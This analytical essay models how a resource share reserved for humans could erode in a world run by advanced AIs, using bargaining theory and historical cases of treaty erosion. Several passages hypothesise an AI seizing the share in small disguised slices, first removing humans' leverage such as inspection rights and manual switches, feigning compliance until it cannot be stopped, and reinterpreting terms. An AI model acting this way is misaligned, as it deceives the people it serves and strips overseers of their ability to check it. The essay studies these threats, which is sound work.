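# How a protected human share could erode in a world of advanced AIs without an open breach

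## What a protected human share is and how it can shrink

A protected human share is the resources that an agreement or legal order reserves for humans in a world where AIs own or control nearly everything else. It might consist of land, sunlight, energy, income or a fraction of some total. The idea comes up in speculation about the world after superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds at almost every task. Much of that speculation ends with humans either extinct or in command of their machines. A protected share is part of an intermediate outcome, in which people live on an allotment, perhaps in great comfort, alongside AIs they could neither defeat nor outbid.

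*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a fairly generous human share. The essay predicts that AIs will take almost all of the about 4 billion galaxies reachable from Earth and leave humanity a sliver. Since a mature superintelligence could run a pleasant human civilisation on very little matter, that sliver might support almost any quality of life. The AIs would only have to care slightly, about as much as humans would care to save a civilisation of thinking octopuses from extinction if doing so took little effort and was safe. But according to the essay, the AIs must also keep that slight concern from drifting away in their successors, however distant.

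Here, "compact" means whatever assigns the human share and binds the AIs to respect it, whether that is a treaty, a statute, ordinary property law or just a settled practice.

### The price of sparing Earth

The best-known estimate of how small a share could be comes from a calculation about sunlight. An AI civilisation with large ambitions would eventually want most of the Sun's energy, and could gather it with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A complete swarm would leave Earth in the dark. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) asked how much energy the swarm's owner would give up by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth.

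Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d, so it covers an area πR² on a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore receives a fraction R²/4d² of the Sun's output. With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky compares this to the fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, then about $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, which Arnault does not give to everyone who wants it.

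Yudkowsky concludes that superintelligences that do not care about humans will not spare Earth its sunlight, however little it needs, because letting the light through always leaves them with slightly less and gets them nothing they value in return. Trade would not change this. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that a strong producer can gain by trading with a weak one, but it does not show that humans could use $77 of sunlight to produce more of what an AI values than the AI could produce with it. Yudkowsky is answering only people who think humanity is safe simply because the Solar System is large, and he accepts that an AI that wanted humans alive could easily spare the sunlight.

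A reply to the essay *But why would the AI kill us?* starts from equally small numbers but reaches the opposite conclusion. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies would readily spend more than that on many aims, including not killing people they mostly do not care about. On this view, even a very faint preference for sparing humans would be enough. Both sides agree that sparing humans would take a tiny share of AIs' resources, but they disagree about whether AIs would have any motive to give it up. A compact is one way to supply that motive, but Yudkowsky's arithmetic still applies after everyone has signed. The gap in the swarm that lets sunlight reach Earth also lets energy go uncollected, so an AI that can narrow it a little without consequences gains a little energy every year for as long as the Sun shines.

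The figure is also a minimum. *Welfare biology and AI*, an essay on the future of animal welfare, calculates the gap needed in a swarm at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The gap has to follow Earth around its orbit. If the collectors have thrusters and can move aside as Earth passes, the owner loses only the half-billionth. If the owner wants simple collectors that can't move aside, the whole band that the line from the Sun to Earth sweeps in a year has to stay empty. That band covers about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sphere, nearly a hundred thousand times as much, which would raise Arnault's $77 to almost $7 million.

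Neither design keeps working without maintenance. Collectors fail and drift, and if nobody replaces them or clears them away, the swarm gradually begins to shade Earth. Repeated cuts to the maintenance budget would be enough to cause this, even if no AI decided to darken the planet.

How large the share must be depends heavily on what it is for. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 gigawatts, roughly a two-hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. That figure leaves out farmland, forests and everything else people might want. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of all the resources AIs could ever reach, mostly because it would delay their industrial expansion. Keeping humans only as uploads, minds scanned and run on computers, might take about a trillionth. An AI bound to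 "keep humanity alive" could therefore choose uploads over preserving Earth, give up about a thousandth as much, and still claim to have kept its word.

One commenter on those notes objected that a billionth, though a small fraction, could still be an entire galaxy, and that an AI thinking about what it could do with a galaxy may not find the sacrifice trivial. If 4 billion galaxies are reachable, a billionth would be four of them. The reply was that caring slightly just means being willing to give up a billionth. That is a fair definition, but it leaves open whether AIs would care in that way.

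### A compact for 100 units

The rest of the argument uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a compact grants humans 100 units of resources a year, in an economy where AIs and humans together use 1 million. Humans then hold one ten-thousandth of the total, which is far more than the sunlight figure.

Their share can shrink in amount, if fewer than 100 units arrive; as a fraction, if the total grows and the 100 units do not; or in usefulness, if 100 units arrive but people can do less with them. Any of these losses can happen without the others. If the whole economy doubles every ten years, after a century it uses about a billion units and humans hold roughly a ten-millionth of it, even though they have always received the 100 units the compact promised.

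Usefulness is the hardest of the three to measure, and probably the easiest to reduce without a quarrel. The AIs might deliver the agreed land without the water rights, or the agreed computing time on machines that only they can switch on. An inspector who only counted units would miss this kind of loss. Richard Ngo (2026), in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, treats autonomy as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others act as adversaries. By that test, 100 units that reach people through a grid run by AIs may be worth less than 60 units from fields and power stations that people run themselves, since the AIs can cut off the grid in a dispute.

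People will also disagree about which loss matters. Someone who wants decent lives for the humans now alive need not be very worried if the fraction falls towards zero, but someone with larger hopes for humanity has reason to be. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a given amount of matter supports only so much computation, so a fixed share limits what human minds, or minds descended from them, could ever become. In the very distant future, when stars have burned out and resources everywhere are running down, a fixed share also limits how long those minds can last.

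### Seizure, dilution and erosion

The simplest way for humans to lose the 100 units is for the AIs to take them all at once. This would be an open breach, a violation that every party recognises. Humans might be unable to do anything about it, but they would know it had happened, and so would any AI with an interest in the compact. Most writing about AI takeover has concerned sudden losses of this kind.

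Dilution shrinks the human share without any violation. Humans keep everything they had while the AI economy outgrows them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) work out how this could happen among human families once machines can do all the work. They argue that capital accumulation corrected itself in the past because more machines per worker raised wages and lowered the return on each machine. When machines can fully replace workers, that correction stops and nearly all income goes to the owners of capital. If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, inequality would level off at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, where 1 means one person gets everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If some owners save more or earn better returns, inequality does not level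 off.

Trammell and Patel write about rich and poor people, but the same arithmetic applies when the fast savers are AIs. Suppose human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 5 per cent. After a century, humans are nineteen times as rich as they were, but even though nobody has stolen anything, the ratio of their wealth to the AIs' has fallen to about a seventh of its starting value.

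*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls the result relative disempowerment, in which humans keep substantial wealth and purchasing power but progressively lose influence over what the economy does. Rapid growth can hide this loss from the people it affects. The paper draws a cultural parallel with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal within modern states.

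Dilution can also reduce the amount humans have, depending on how the compact defines their share. Kulveit and colleagues describe absolute disempowerment, in which humans struggle to meet basic needs inside a wealthy economy, for instance because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the 100 units are a money income and the price of necessities doubles, humans can buy only what 50 units used to buy, even though no AI has taken any of their money. A compact that reserves the land and energy themselves avoids this problem. Dilution also makes the compact harder to enforce, because economic power brings political influence, as Kulveit and colleagues stress, and a party that holds a ten-millionth of the economy has little to spend on defending the terms.

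Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of slow decline leave the social mechanisms underspecified, treat technology as the driver of everything, and include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios hardly resist, whereas English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do name pressures such as competition between firms. Past strikes and riots also worked, when they worked, because employers and states needed the people involved, and the AIs in a world of protected shares would not need them. But Jedlička is right that calling a decline gradual doesn't explain it. Anyone who predicts that a share will shrink should explain who would take what and why nobody would stop them.

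Erosion differs from both seizure and dilution. It begins with encroachment, which is a taking or restriction that reduces the share but is too small or too arguable for the parties to treat as an open breach. Erosion is the cumulative loss from many encroachments, from many reinterpretations of the terms, or from the gradual replacement of some AIs by others. Suppose humans start with 100 units and the AIs deliver 1 per cent less each year than the year before. Humans never lose more than one unit in a year, but they receive only 37 units after a century and 13 after two. An honest audit would find that humans got all the compact promised them under dilution, but under erosion it would find a shortfall, or at least an argument about whether there is one.

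### Three mechanisms and two kinds of world

Three mechanisms could produce such a shortfall. The first is small takings, in which an AI takes one slice after another, each worth less than the effort of responding. The second is reinterpretation, in which the compact's text stays the same but the accepted meaning of its terms narrows, until "sunlight" or "humanity" covers less than the humans who agreed to it intended. The third is selection, in which AIs that give up resources for the human share grow more slowly than AIs that do not, by a margin that depends on the share's size, and over time the AIs that give humans nothing come to hold most of the power.

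How these mechanisms work depends on how many AIs there are and how they relate to one another. In a multipolar world, several AIs, or several powers run by AIs, have comparable strength, and none can dictate to the rest. A dominant AI is a single AI, or a perfectly coordinated group of AIs, that no rival can check. It has no competitor to fall behind, so it can stay generous indefinitely, but if it starts to reduce the 100 units, nobody is in a position to object. In a multipolar world, rivals could object, and Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights* (2026), expects them to protect everyone's property for the sake of their own. But rivals also compete, and each would be slightly better off if the others provided for the humans.

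## Why small takings go unanswered

If an AI delivers 99 units instead of 100, humans can retaliate or let it go. Letting it go will often be sensible, and it may look just as sensible next year, when 98 arrive. Thomas Schelling described the Cold War version of this trap in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Taking things slice by slice like this is usually called salami tactics.

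Schelling was sure that a child invented the tactic of taking a little at a time. A child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his bare feet submerged, which doesn't yet count as going in. Then he stands up, with no more of him wet than before. He starts to wade at the same depth, then goes a little deeper, arguing that he moves back and forth so it averages out. Before long the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

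A child told to stay out of the water can end up swimming without the parent ever deciding to allow it. At each step the rule was unclear, and enforcing it would have meant a quarrel over an inch of water. Schelling thought most commitments were like this, because nobody can define them in exact detail. A government that would go to war over its border will not do so the first time a few drunken soldiers wander across. Below some threshold the commitment doesn't operate, and usually nobody knows where that threshold is. A rival can look for it by stopping a convoy or flying over a border. If it meets resistance, it calls the incident an accident. If nobody objects, it has a precedent and does the same again on a larger scale.

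An AI that runs most of the economy would have plenty of excuses for small takings, such as a software fault or an outage for repairs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on how AI companies use their own systems, an AI could also gain power through thousands of tiny adjustments that look natural and even helpful to the people watching. Schelling describes a similar tactic among landlords, who rarely throw a tenant out by force. They turn off the water and electricity and wait, and the tenant never suffers enough on any one day to start a fight over it.

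### The arithmetic of a response

Suppose the whole human share, including everything it will yield in future, is worth 100 to humans. Each small taking permanently removes 1 of this value. Each response, whether an embargo, an act of sabotage or an appeal to a rival AI, leaves humans worse off by 5.

Suppose a human share worth 100 is taken in slices worth 1 each, and each response uses up 5. If one response restores the slice and ends the series, humans should respond to the first slice. They give up 5 to keep 100, and waiting would lose them 1 per slice without making the response any smaller. If a response restores only the slice it answers, humans give up 5 to save 1, so they do better to let the slice go. The same is true of every slice, and answering all hundred would use up 500 to save a share worth 100. Humans therefore lose the whole share without making a mistake at any step.

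Most real responses would fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose a response has some chance of ending the series and otherwise restores just one slice. It is worth making if that chance is above about 4 per cent with 100 units left, 8 per cent with 50 left, or 44 per cent with 10 left. Once fewer than 5 units remain, even a response certain to end the series isn't worth making. The case for responding is therefore strongest at the first slice, when a response would look petty, and weakens while humans wait for their losses to look serious.

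The hopeful case runs into difficulty if both sides know all these numbers. When one unit remains, humans will not give up 5 to save it, and the AI knows that. When two remain, a response can't protect the last one, so humans would again give up 5 to save 1. The same reasoning applies at every earlier step, back to 100, so the AI can assume that humans will not repeat an early show of anger. A response ends the series of takings only if it destroys the AI's means of taking more or changes what the AI expects humans to do next.

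Schelling's remedy was a reputation for being a little unreasonable. A country that sometimes reacts when it doesn't need to makes every loophole less inviting, like "an occasional booby trap placed at random". In the running example, suppose the AI loses 20 units from each response and humans respond to one slice in ten, chosen at random. The AI then expects to lose 2 units for every slice worth 1. Humans lose an average of half a unit per slice from responding, which is less than the slice is worth. They still need a response that hurts the AI that much. When a slice is chosen, they must also carry out the response, even though they lose more from it than from the slice. But the threat can work. Schelling noted that the Soviet Union kept taking risks in Cuba for a long time, apparently without realising that American tolerance had a limit.

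### When slicing pays

Schelling sketched the tactic in a few pages. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, gave it a definition and a formal model. The phrase itself goes back at least to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have got rid of his rivals by "cutting them off like slices of salami". For Maass the tactic has four features:

- an enduring rivalry, in which each side counts the other's gain as its own loss
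- the fait accompli, a gain taken without agreement, which leaves the other side to accept it or to escalate
- a scope too limited to provoke major retaliation
- the prospect of doing it again

In the model, a defender who accepts a fait accompli loses an amount i now and fears losing a further amount x later. Retaliation costs r and reverses the taking with probability v. The defender should accept whenever

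r > v(i + x).

With the numbers above, i is 1 and r is 5. If retaliation is certain to work, humans should accept the loss unless they fear losing more than 4 further units. If it works only half the time, that threshold rises to 9 units. Their choice therefore depends heavily on whether they see a slice as part of a series.

Combining this with the aggressor's calculation, Maass finds five conditions that make slicing attractive: retaliation is damaging, reversal is unlikely, the taking itself is easy, the defender has little fear of further takings, and the aggressor expects to make more of them. The last two explain why so much lying accompanies the tactic, since an aggressor does best when it plans many more slices and the defender expects no more.

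The United States acquired Florida from Spain through a series of small takings. In 1810 President James Madison sent an agent, William Wykoff, to encourage revolt in West Florida. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison annexed the district, citing the collapse of Spanish order. In 1812 another agent, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves Patriots and seized Amelia Island on the Atlantic coast. When Britain protested, Madison disavowed Mathews but told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots give the land back. Mobile surrendered to the Americans without a fight in 1813. Five years later General Andrew Jackson, who had orders to fight the Seminoles, took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. President James Monroe rebuked Jackson and then declared that Spain no longer governed Florida.

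Spain resented all of this but could do very little about it. It had a civil war at home until 1813, rebels were breaking up its empire in South America, and the European powers refused to send military help. It would have lost far more than Florida in a war with the United States. In 1819 it ceded Florida, and the United States agreed to pay up to $5 million in private claims against Spain. Spain also got the concession it wanted most, a firm boundary further west. Six years later John Quincy Adams, who had negotiated that boundary, told his envoy in Mexico to explore moving it.

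Maass chose Florida because it fits the model well, so the case illustrates the five conditions but does not test them. Spain was also so weak by 1818 that a blunt ultimatum might have worked too.

An aggressor can also sometimes gain from a taking that is punished. If it expects to lose u from retaliation and c from the taking itself, it should still go ahead when (1 − v)(i + x) is greater than c + u, where x now stands for the further gains it expects. Maass reads Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 this way. Russia probably expected sanctions, and its prime minister put their cost at more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but they did not return Crimea to Ukraine. A human response that hurts an AI without restoring the slice it took could fail for the same reason.

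### How often states do this

States gain land from one another mainly by fait accompli. In *By fait accompli, not coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman found that states seized territory this way 112 times between 1918 and 2016, while only 13 publicly declared threats persuaded another state to hand territory over. The comparison leaves out private threats, and because it counts gains and not attempts, it can't show that a grab is more likely to succeed than a threat. Still, the gap is very large, and researchers had mostly studied threats.

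States that grabbed land also tended to choose their targets selectively. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), Altman found that two-thirds of land grabs since 1918 aimed at a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. Grabs in such places were more likely to succeed without a war. Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) adds that aggressors increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. The equivalents in a human share might be an empty orbit or a reserve of computing time that nobody has used for years.

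These counts cover faits accomplis, which need not happen in small steps. Jackson (2016) notes in *Grappling with the Fait Accompli* that Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal all at once in 1956. According to the Dickey Center's summary of Altman's 2026 book *Taking Territory*, miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, and the motives often involved image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. AIs may have none of those motives, so the record is a poor guide to how often they would try to take things. It is a better guide to how defenders respond when someone takes something they can live without.

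### When each loss weakens the defender

So far, humans have lost only 1 unit with each slice. But land, energy and computing power are also what humans would use to resist the next slice. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modeled this problem for states bargaining over territory. Here the two sides are an AI and humanity.

Humans and the AI divide a prize of size 1, of which the AI holds a fraction x. Each year the AI imposes a new division, and humans either accept it or fight. The winner of a fight keeps the whole prize forever. The AI wins with probability p(x), where x is its holding before the latest taking, because it has not had time to turn the new gains into strength. If humans accept, the AI starts the next year with a larger x and a better chance of winning a fight. Both sides value next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's.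 Humans lose c in any fight, where 1 is the value of holding the whole prize for a year.

For humans, fighting now is worth

(1 − p(x_old))/(1 − δ) − c.

Accepting is worth this year's remaining holding, 1 − x_new, plus δ times the value of being able to fight next year at worse odds. The AI does best by taking exactly enough to make these two equal. In the simplest case each side's chance of winning matches the fraction it holds, so p(x) = x, and the AI's yearly slice comes to

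c(1 − δ)².

With δ at 0.95, holding the whole prize for ever is worth 20. If a fight costs humans 4, a fifth of that, the AI takes 1 per cent of the prize every year. If it starts with half, humans lose their entire share in 50 years without ever fighting. Greater patience slows this a great deal but doesn't prevent it. With δ at 0.99, the AI takes 0.04 per cent a year, and the same loss happens over 1,250 years.

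In this model, both sides can foresee the whole sequence of takings from the beginning. Humans accept each one because the AI makes it small enough that fighting would leave them no better off.

How much humans lose depends heavily on whether the things they lose also protect them. If the odds of winning stayed fixed regardless of what humans held, the AI would take c(1 − δ), which is 20 per cent of the prize, in the first year and then stop for good. If each loss also weakens humans' protection, the AI takes small slices that need twenty years to add up to as much, but the taking continues after that. People whose ability to respond depends on something outside the share could therefore suffer a painful loss and keep the rest.

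The outcome also depends on how steeply power falls as holdings fall. If losing a small share of territory lowers a side's chance of winning a fight by more than that share, the side that starts out smaller loses everything or nearly everything. If it lowers the chance by less, each taking is smaller than the last and the division stabilizes. For example, if the chance of winning falls only half as fast as holdings, and the other numbers stay as before, humans end up keeping a tenth of the prize. They would still have a 30% chance of winning at that point, so the AI could not take more without provoking a fight.

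Peace in this model requires that power change smoothly. In Fearon's counterexample, a river separates two states, and whichever army crosses it can overrun the other side. For humans, the river might be the last power station that runs without AI help, or the codes for a shutdown system. Suppose humans and the AI each hold half of a prize worth 20 units, and each side would lose 2 units by fighting now. The AI would win four fights in five today, and every fight after one more taking. Fighting now is worth 2 units to humans, a fifth of the prize minus the 2 they lose. Giving way is worth at most half a unit for one more year and nothing after that, so they refuse. The AI also prefers to fight, because fighting is worth 14 units to it and keeping half the prize for ever is worth 10.

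The AI and humans would both prefer a settlement that gave the AI three-quarters, worth 15 to the AI and 5 to humans. But once the AI was across the river, it would have every reason to take the remaining quarter, and humans know it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) finds the same mechanism behind preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. In both cases, a large and rapid shift in power can lead to war because the side gaining power can't bind itself to a settlement.

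Fearon finds a similar danger when the prize comes in lumps. A patient defender may refuse to give up even the smallest lump, and then either the division stops changing or the two sides fight. The peaceful result also requires both sides to be equally patient. Maass cites political scientist Thomas Chadefaux's point that bargaining over sources of power can end in war when the parties value the future differently. Humans and AIs may well differ in this way, since an AI that expects to run for millions of years could be far more patient than a government facing an election.

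### Whether an AI would need to slice

An AI much stronger than humanity would not need any of this. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling remarks that with enough military force a country "may not need to bargain", because it can take what it wants.

Fearon's model predicts the same result for a share as small as the one in the running example, where humans hold 100 units out of a million. If their chance of winning a fight is also one in ten thousand, then fighting costs them 4 and offers almost nothing in return. The AI can take 1 per cent of the whole economy without provoking a fight, which is a hundred times everything humans own. It can therefore demand their entire share in the first year, and their best course is to submit. Fearon writes of very weak states preferring to "go out of business" quietly. The model predicts gradual loss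 when the parties can still hurt each other.

Slicing therefore matters only if the AI has someone to fear. Humans might hold leverage that a count of units leaves out, such as control of a few chip factories or the ability to wreck something the AI needs. Other AIs might be willing to punish it, or might offer humans somewhere else to go. In the model in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), having that alternative can lead an AI to skim from humans instead of stealing outright. But the slice comes out of the humans' share, so i in Maass's formula is close to zero for a rival AI, and the rival will respond only if it fears that it may be next.

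Even slight leverage could be enough to protect the human share, because a slice of it is worth so little to the AI. One unit adds about a millionth to what the AI already owns. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a response that destroyed a thousandth of its holdings would cancel that gain. An AI that made this calculation would probably leave the share alone as long as anyone could still do the AI modest harm. It might be more dangerous when it doesn't make the calculation, for example if routine budget cuts let its solar collectors drift into Earth's sunlight.

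The calculation also assumes that the AI knows what humans can do. Goldstein (2025) argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that information failures are especially likely between AIs and humans, in part because AI capabilities are hard to measure. An AI that was unsure what humans can do would have an extra reason to take a small part of the human share, since humans' reaction would reveal how much leverage they have left. This uncertainty would also make a fatal misjudgement by either side more likely.

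If an AI set out to take the whole share by slices, it would do well to begin with the slices that give humans leverage. An inspection right or a manual switch may be worth almost nothing in units and still determine whether humans can respond to the next fifty takings. If humans recognized this, they would be in the position of the state beside the river, and they might fight. But they would let the slice go if they counted only units, because they would lose 1 by giving it up and 5 by responding.

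An AI whose strength was growing anyway might take nothing for now. If it expected that in ten years no one could stop it, its safest plan would be to honour the compact scrupulously until then. Humans could infer little from its good behaviour about what it would do afterwards. If they suspected such a plan, they would have a reason to act early, while a response could still work, which is how preventive wars begin in Powell's account.

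Once humans have no leverage, and no other AI will act for them, v is zero and no taking is worth resisting, however large. An open breach would be as safe for the AI as a small taking. The share would last as long as the AIs wanted it to. It could still shrink slowly through neglect, or because AIs that cared about humans lost ground to others, but salami tactics would not be the reason. People could still use clear boundaries and running totals of past losses to see what was happening, but nobody could act on what they saw. For humans unsure whether they had reached that point, small takings with careful excuses would be mildly good news, because an AI that made excuses would probably still think someone could stop it.

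## How promises to weaker parties have been reinterpreted and worn down

If an AI can change what the compact means, it may not have to risk a response by taking part of the human share. Under the new reading, it never owed the missing units, so an inspector who checks deliveries against that reading will find nothing wrong.

Some of the best evidence of how promises to weaker parties erode comes from land that the United States reserved for Native American tribes. The General Allotment Act of 1887, or Dawes Act, broke up reservations into plots for individuals and families. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* puts tribal land at 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when allotment ended. Tribes lost about 60 million acres through cessions or as "surplus" land for settlers and companies, and another 27 million under later laws that made individual plots easier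 to lose. These losses add up to 87 million acres, slightly less than the overall drop of 90 million, and the National Library of Medicine's *1887* gives a total of just over 86 million. If a human share of 100 units shrank at the rate the Foundation's figures imply, about 2.2 per cent a year, 35 units would be left after 47 years.

Congress did most of this openly, and officials often described it as a way to help. They redefined words, paid in a different unit, treated silence as consent, and collected signatures from people who could not judge what they were signing.

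### Redefining need, competence and membership

The Dawes Act's sponsors assumed that a Native family needed a farm. Plots usually ran from 40 to 160 acres, and the rest of the reservation counted as surplus, which the government could buy from the tribe and sell to settlers. On many reservations, officials classified the most productive land as surplus. They could do this while agreeing that the tribes should keep what they needed, because officials decided how much that was and based their answer on a way of life that many tribes did not have.

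A compact that promised humans "what they need" would have the same weakness. If an AI persuaded everyone to define "need" as the 800 gigawatts that human bodies run on, it could treat the sunlight falling on forests and oceans as surplus.

The later losses depended on the word "competent". The government normally held legal title to each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could not sell the land and the state could not tax it. The Burke Act of 1906 let the interior secretary end the trust early by issuing a fee patent, which conveyed full ownership, to anyone he judged competent. The owner could then sell or mortgage the land, and the county could tax it.

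*I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) traces how the meaning of "competence" changed. At first it meant qualities such as thrift and industry. In April 1917 Cato Sells, the commissioner of Indian affairs, announced that every Native person with half Indian ancestry or less would get a land patent, whether they wanted one or not. His agency, the Indian Office, issued more than 17,000 patents between 1917 and 1920, over half of the 32,000 it issued from 1906 onwards, which covered 4.2 million acres. It forced about 10,000 of them on people who had not agreed.

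Officials had good reason to know what would follow, because in 1908 the agency had found that 60 per cent of the people with fee patents had already lost their land. Many owners could not pay the new taxes, so they sold the land, mortgaged it and defaulted, or lost it at a tax auction.

By this stage officials could treat almost anything as evidence of competence. An agent at the Crow Creek reservation remarked in 1912 that asking for a patent looked like proof of incompetence, since the applicant was volunteering to pay tax on land he could already use. A few years later the superintendent at the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho thought that refusing a patent was a sign of competence. The label "incompetent" was just as loose, since the agency could apply it to someone with no legal disability, according to the GAO, Congress's auditor.

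India's government once tried to avoid keeping a promise by leaving nobody entitled to it. When the princes merged their states into India in the late 1940s, the government promised them annual tax-free payments called privy purses, and the 1950 constitution guaranteed the money to each "Ruler". In September 1970 a bill to abolish the purses fell a fraction of a vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the upper house. The president then withdrew recognition from all the princes. The constitution defined a Ruler as someone the president recognised, so the guarantee remained in place without covering anyone.

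The Supreme Court of India struck the order down that December. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi won a large majority a few months later, and Parliament amended the constitution to abolish the purses before the end of 1971. The redefinition failed because a court could overrule the government, but the promise lasted only another year before the government gathered enough votes to repeal it.

The word "human" might be easier to reinterpret than "Ruler". A compact could leave it unclear whether "human" includes uploads, people whose brains are mostly implants, or descendants who have edited their genes beyond recognition. An AI might gain from a narrow definition because it would have fewer people to provide for. It might gain even more from a wide definition that included uploads, because they would take far fewer resources to support.

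### Paying in a different unit

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) concerned a treaty promise with an unusually clear safeguard. According to EBSCO, the Kiowa and Comanche gave up claims to 90 million acres in the 1867 Medicine Lodge treaty in exchange for a reservation of 2.9 million. The teaching guide *Lone Wolf v Hitchcock* quotes the treaty's guarantee of "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the reservation. The two tribes and the Apaches who joined them could cede any of this land only if three-quarters of the adult men signed.

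In 1892 a federal commission returned with 456 signatures on an agreement to exchange about 2.15 million acres for $2 million, or 93 cents an acre. The government's agent on the reservation certified that there were 562 adult men, so 422 signatures would have been enough. A payment roll from the following winter listed 639 men aged 21 or over, or 725 over 18. By those counts, the agreement was 23 or 87 signatures short. The agent who supplied the lower number was also due to receive land under the agreement, as if he were a member of the tribes, until Congress removed that clause.

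The tribes also said the interpreters had misled them. They had heard $2.50 an acre, but the text gave about $1. The Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock (1901)* describes most of the signatures on the final version as counterfeit. Congress changed some of the terms without going back to the tribes. In 1900 it passed the agreement as section 6 of a bill whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho.

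Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued. The Supreme Court declined to examine the fraud or the missing signatures because it held that Congress could override a treaty with a tribe. It presumed that Congress had acted in good faith and called the exchange "a mere change in the form of investment". It said the tribes could take any injury up with Congress. Settlers had been claiming the land since August 1901, when the case was still on appeal.

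The court's phrase has some logic, since trustees often sell land and hold the money, and if the price is fair the beneficiary may be no poorer. At $2.50 an acre the land would have brought about $5.4 million, but the tribes needed land to graze cattle. They had told Congress in 1899 that the climate made crops unreliable and that they would have to live by ranching. The government did add 480,000 acres of common grazing land to the individual plots, which was a real concession but still less than a fifth of the old reservation.

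Changing the unit of payment can also cause losses that appear only later. Suppose an AI owes humans 100 units of energy a year and replaces this with a fixed yearly payment that buys 100 units today. If the price of energy rises by 2 per cent a year, the payment will buy only 37 units after 50 years, even though the AI will have paid in full every year.

### Treating silence as consent

Letting a slice go can be sensible when it is worth 1 unit and responding would use up 5, but it is much less sensible if the other side can later cite the silence as agreement.

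Three Coeur d'Alene landowners, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe, refused their fee patents and would not pay the taxes. They argued that the land was still in trust, because the government had promised 25 years of trust and nobody had asked them about ending it early. The reservation's superintendent replied that every Indian in the United States could meet in council for a year without changing the law. But the Supreme Court had already held in *Choate v. Trapp* (1912) that a promised tax exemption was a property right, which Congress could not take back. In 1923, after Wildshoe had dropped out, a federal appeals court ruled that Antelope and Smo had never received full title, since they had not applied for it and had plainly refused it.

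The ruling could have helped thousands of people, but according to McMillen, the Indian Office applied it narrowly. Officials offered to cancel a patent only if the owner could prove that they had protested or had never applied, and often the officials insisted on proof of protest. They treated people who had taken the document quietly as having agreed to it. Some of these people had been soldiers in the First World War when their patents were issued. One Potawatomi man learned of his patent nearly ten years later, after the county had sold his land for unpaid tax. Hattie Clifford, at the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, signed because her neighbours said that anyone who didn't sign would lose their land. Owners who mortgaged their land to pay the tax also lost the chance to cancel their patents, even though the tax had been illegal.

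In 1922, a Justice Department lawyer advised against an appeal, arguing in part that the Interior Department had been issuing patents without consent since 1906, so the law must allow it. By that reasoning, officials who broke a rule for long enough could cite their own conduct as evidence that the law allowed it.

The Oneida Nation of New York lost land over a much longer period. Its reservation once covered 300,000 acres. The Oneidas had sold all but 5,000 acres by 1838, and they had 350 left by 1890 and 32 by 1920. New York had bought much of the land without the federal supervision that the law required, including 100,000 acres in a single purchase in 1795. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the Oneidas claim damages for that purchase. In 1997 and 1998 they bought back some parcels on the open market in the city of Sherrill and declined to pay property tax, arguing that the land was part of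 their reservation again.

In *City of Sherrill v. Oneida Indian Nation* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the Oneidas. It relied on doctrines about delay, chiefly laches, which can bar a claim if the claimant has waited too long and others have reasonably relied on the status quo. New York had governed the area for two centuries, and more than 99 per cent of the people living there were not Native. The court barred the Oneidas from "rekindling embers of sovereignty that long ago grew cold". Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, called the holding novel.

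The Oneidas had taken part in claims against the United States in the 1890s and again from 1951. When they sued two New York counties in 1970, the lower courts dismissed the case for raising no federal claim, and the Supreme Court revived it. But in 2005 the Court counted it against them that they had not sued New York or its local governments for most of two centuries.

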